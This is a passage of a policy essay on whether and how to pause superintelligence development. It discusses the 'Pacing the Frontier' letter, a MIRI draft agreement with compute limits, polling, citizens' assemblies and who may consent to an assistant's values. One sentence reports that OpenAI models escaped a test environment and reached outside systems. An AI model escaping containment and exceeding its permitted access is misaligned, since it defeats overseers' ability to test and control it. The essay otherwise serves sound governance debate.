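In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky, the best-known person to have proposed an idealization procedure, now opposes building the kind of system the procedure was meant for, at least with today's methods.

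### Asking for a way to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a much smaller request, called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They worried that AI systems would soon do most AI research and that progress would become too fast for anyone to understand or control.

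The letter's signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it.

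| | Geoengineering non-use proposal (2022) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Pacing the Frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop at once | Public funding for development, outdoor tests, patents and deployment | Development of superintelligence | Nothing |
| What could end the restriction | Left open | At least scientific consensus and public support | No restriction to end |
| Who would decide | Governments that sign | Not stated | Not stated |

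The letter's proposal is like building a stage gate without deciding when to close it. That omission made the letter easy to sign, but it is also the main complaint against it. Soares thought the letter understated the danger and doubted that "security measures" could contain a self-improving AI.

The signatories have power because they build the systems, but they asked a government to act instead of deciding themselves. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that decisions about pace should go through democratic processes, not individual companies, and that the public first needs to know how training is going. Still, the request went to only one government. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

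Tools for slowing development would do little about the idealization procedure. A company can slow down and still choose its assistant's values alone.

### Who would certify the conditions

The Statement does not name anyone who could declare that scientists agree or that the public approves. Similarly, the 2010 biodiversity decision on geoengineering requires an adequate scientific basis but does not appoint anyone to certify it.

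Certifying scientific consensus would be difficult because the dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). They asked that companies isolate models from outside networks during testing, that the tests be independently supervised and that serious security incidents be recorded in a register. They were responding partly to an incident that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, called such incidents engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat.

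An international body could establish what happened in a test, but it would find it harder to decide whether a consensus was "broad" if LeCun's side was satisfied and Hinton's was not. Many of the people who know the systems best also work for companies that profit from them, though the July letter shows that they don't always defend the companies' pace.

A ban on developing superintelligence might also keep researchers from gathering some of the evidence needed to lift it. They can test safety methods on weaker systems, but the results may not hold for a superintelligence. Climate scientists face a similar problem with solar geoengineering, where some tests would be so large that they might amount to deployment.

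The most detailed plan for such a prohibition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with years of success at making AI systems safe, agreement that its methods work, and a single globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously.

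Public support is missing from that list, although the paper sets out to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. The paper limits the council's membership because fewer members can change the rules faster. But the governments of two countries that together have about a fifth of the world's people would then certify a decision for everyone.

Public support is hard to measure too. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The poll doesn't support the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because people who oppose the lack of regulation, or are unsure about it, may still want their country to develop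 superintelligence first. An American poll also can't establish public support in India.

A citizens' assembly might do better. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Choosing its members by lottery would prevent anyone from packing it with allies. Someone would still have to convene the assembly and choose its expert advisers, but that would give them less power than deciding the outcome themselves.

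### The costs of waiting

Scher and colleagues accept that delay has drawbacks. Their plan would allow existing AI systems and specialised tools, such as self-driving cars, but people would go without whatever more capable general systems could do. They think the halt might last for decades, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it.

That argument depends on how long the halt lasts and whose lives it counts. If superintelligence carries a 10% risk of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is 800 million lives. If a safe one would immediately prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, an extremely generous assumption, then each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Each year would therefore be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 0.375 percentage points. A 30-year halt would mean 900 million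 more deaths, which is more than the expected loss, even if it removed the risk entirely.

The halt looks much better if superintelligence would save fewer people, or if the calculation includes future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. But neither assumption determines who may decide on a halt. People who die during the halt from diseases that a safe system could have cured will not have consented to the halt, just as people in a heatwave may not have consented to the non-use of geoengineering.

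The other familiar objection is that rivals would continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in its title. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without global enforcement, might extend that to a couple of years.

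They therefore want governments to locate the specialised chips and limit how much computing power anyone may use for training. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. These limits restrict an AI's capabilities but not its values. The company in the example might be able to install its procedure without approval by using fewer than 10²² operations to retrain an existing assistant.

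Political pressure for some restriction grew towards the end of 2026. In September, lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety called on the companies to work together on the pace of development, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. In November, about a hundred people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters for a treaty between the United States and China, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. One protester, former software engineer Zack Davis, argued that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, its competitors would only get ahead.

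Later that month, Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that the whole industry would probably have to change course to avoid a loss of control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The pause and the ban are still only demands, and the safety accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary.

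### Where the verdicts conflict

Suppose the company consults a representative sample of the world's population and 70% approve of fixing the procedure. The elected parliament of a small Indigenous people refuses to take part. Scientists disagree about whether the new assistant would be safe.

| Claim | What the company must do | Who outside it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, as companies now practise it | Publish the procedure and ask a sample | Nobody |
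| A citizens' council like Frazier's | Get the council to select the procedure | The council, for government contracts |
| Indigenous consent | Obtain agreement on a people's land, data and treatment | Each people, for itself |
| Consent from everyone affected | Obtain everyone's agreement | Anyone |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Wait, if the assistant would be superintelligent | Whoever certifies the conditions |

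The company could reasonably claim to have consulted people, and the 70% would give it a better mandate than any AI developer has now. The parliament's refusal creates a dilemma. If the company leaves the parliament's people out of the procedure, the assistant's values will still affect them, but their wishes will not count towards those values. If it includes them, it ignores the refusal. It could let the parliament state its people's wishes directly instead of predicting them, but other groups would soon ask for the same, and it would be hard to justify turning them down.

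The plan to make the procedure permanent is harder to defend than the procedure itself. Frazier's council could select the procedure, but only for two years. Scientists worried about control would want people to be able to correct it, and a people that consented to it might later learn something that changed its mind. The company could meet these objections by making the procedure temporary and open to revision, but it would then lose the protection against tampering that it wanted, because anyone who controlled the revisions could change what "better informed" means.

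Refusing the procedure altogether would still leave the assistant with values. When the woman asked what was wrong with her, the assistant would answer according to rules the company's staff had written.
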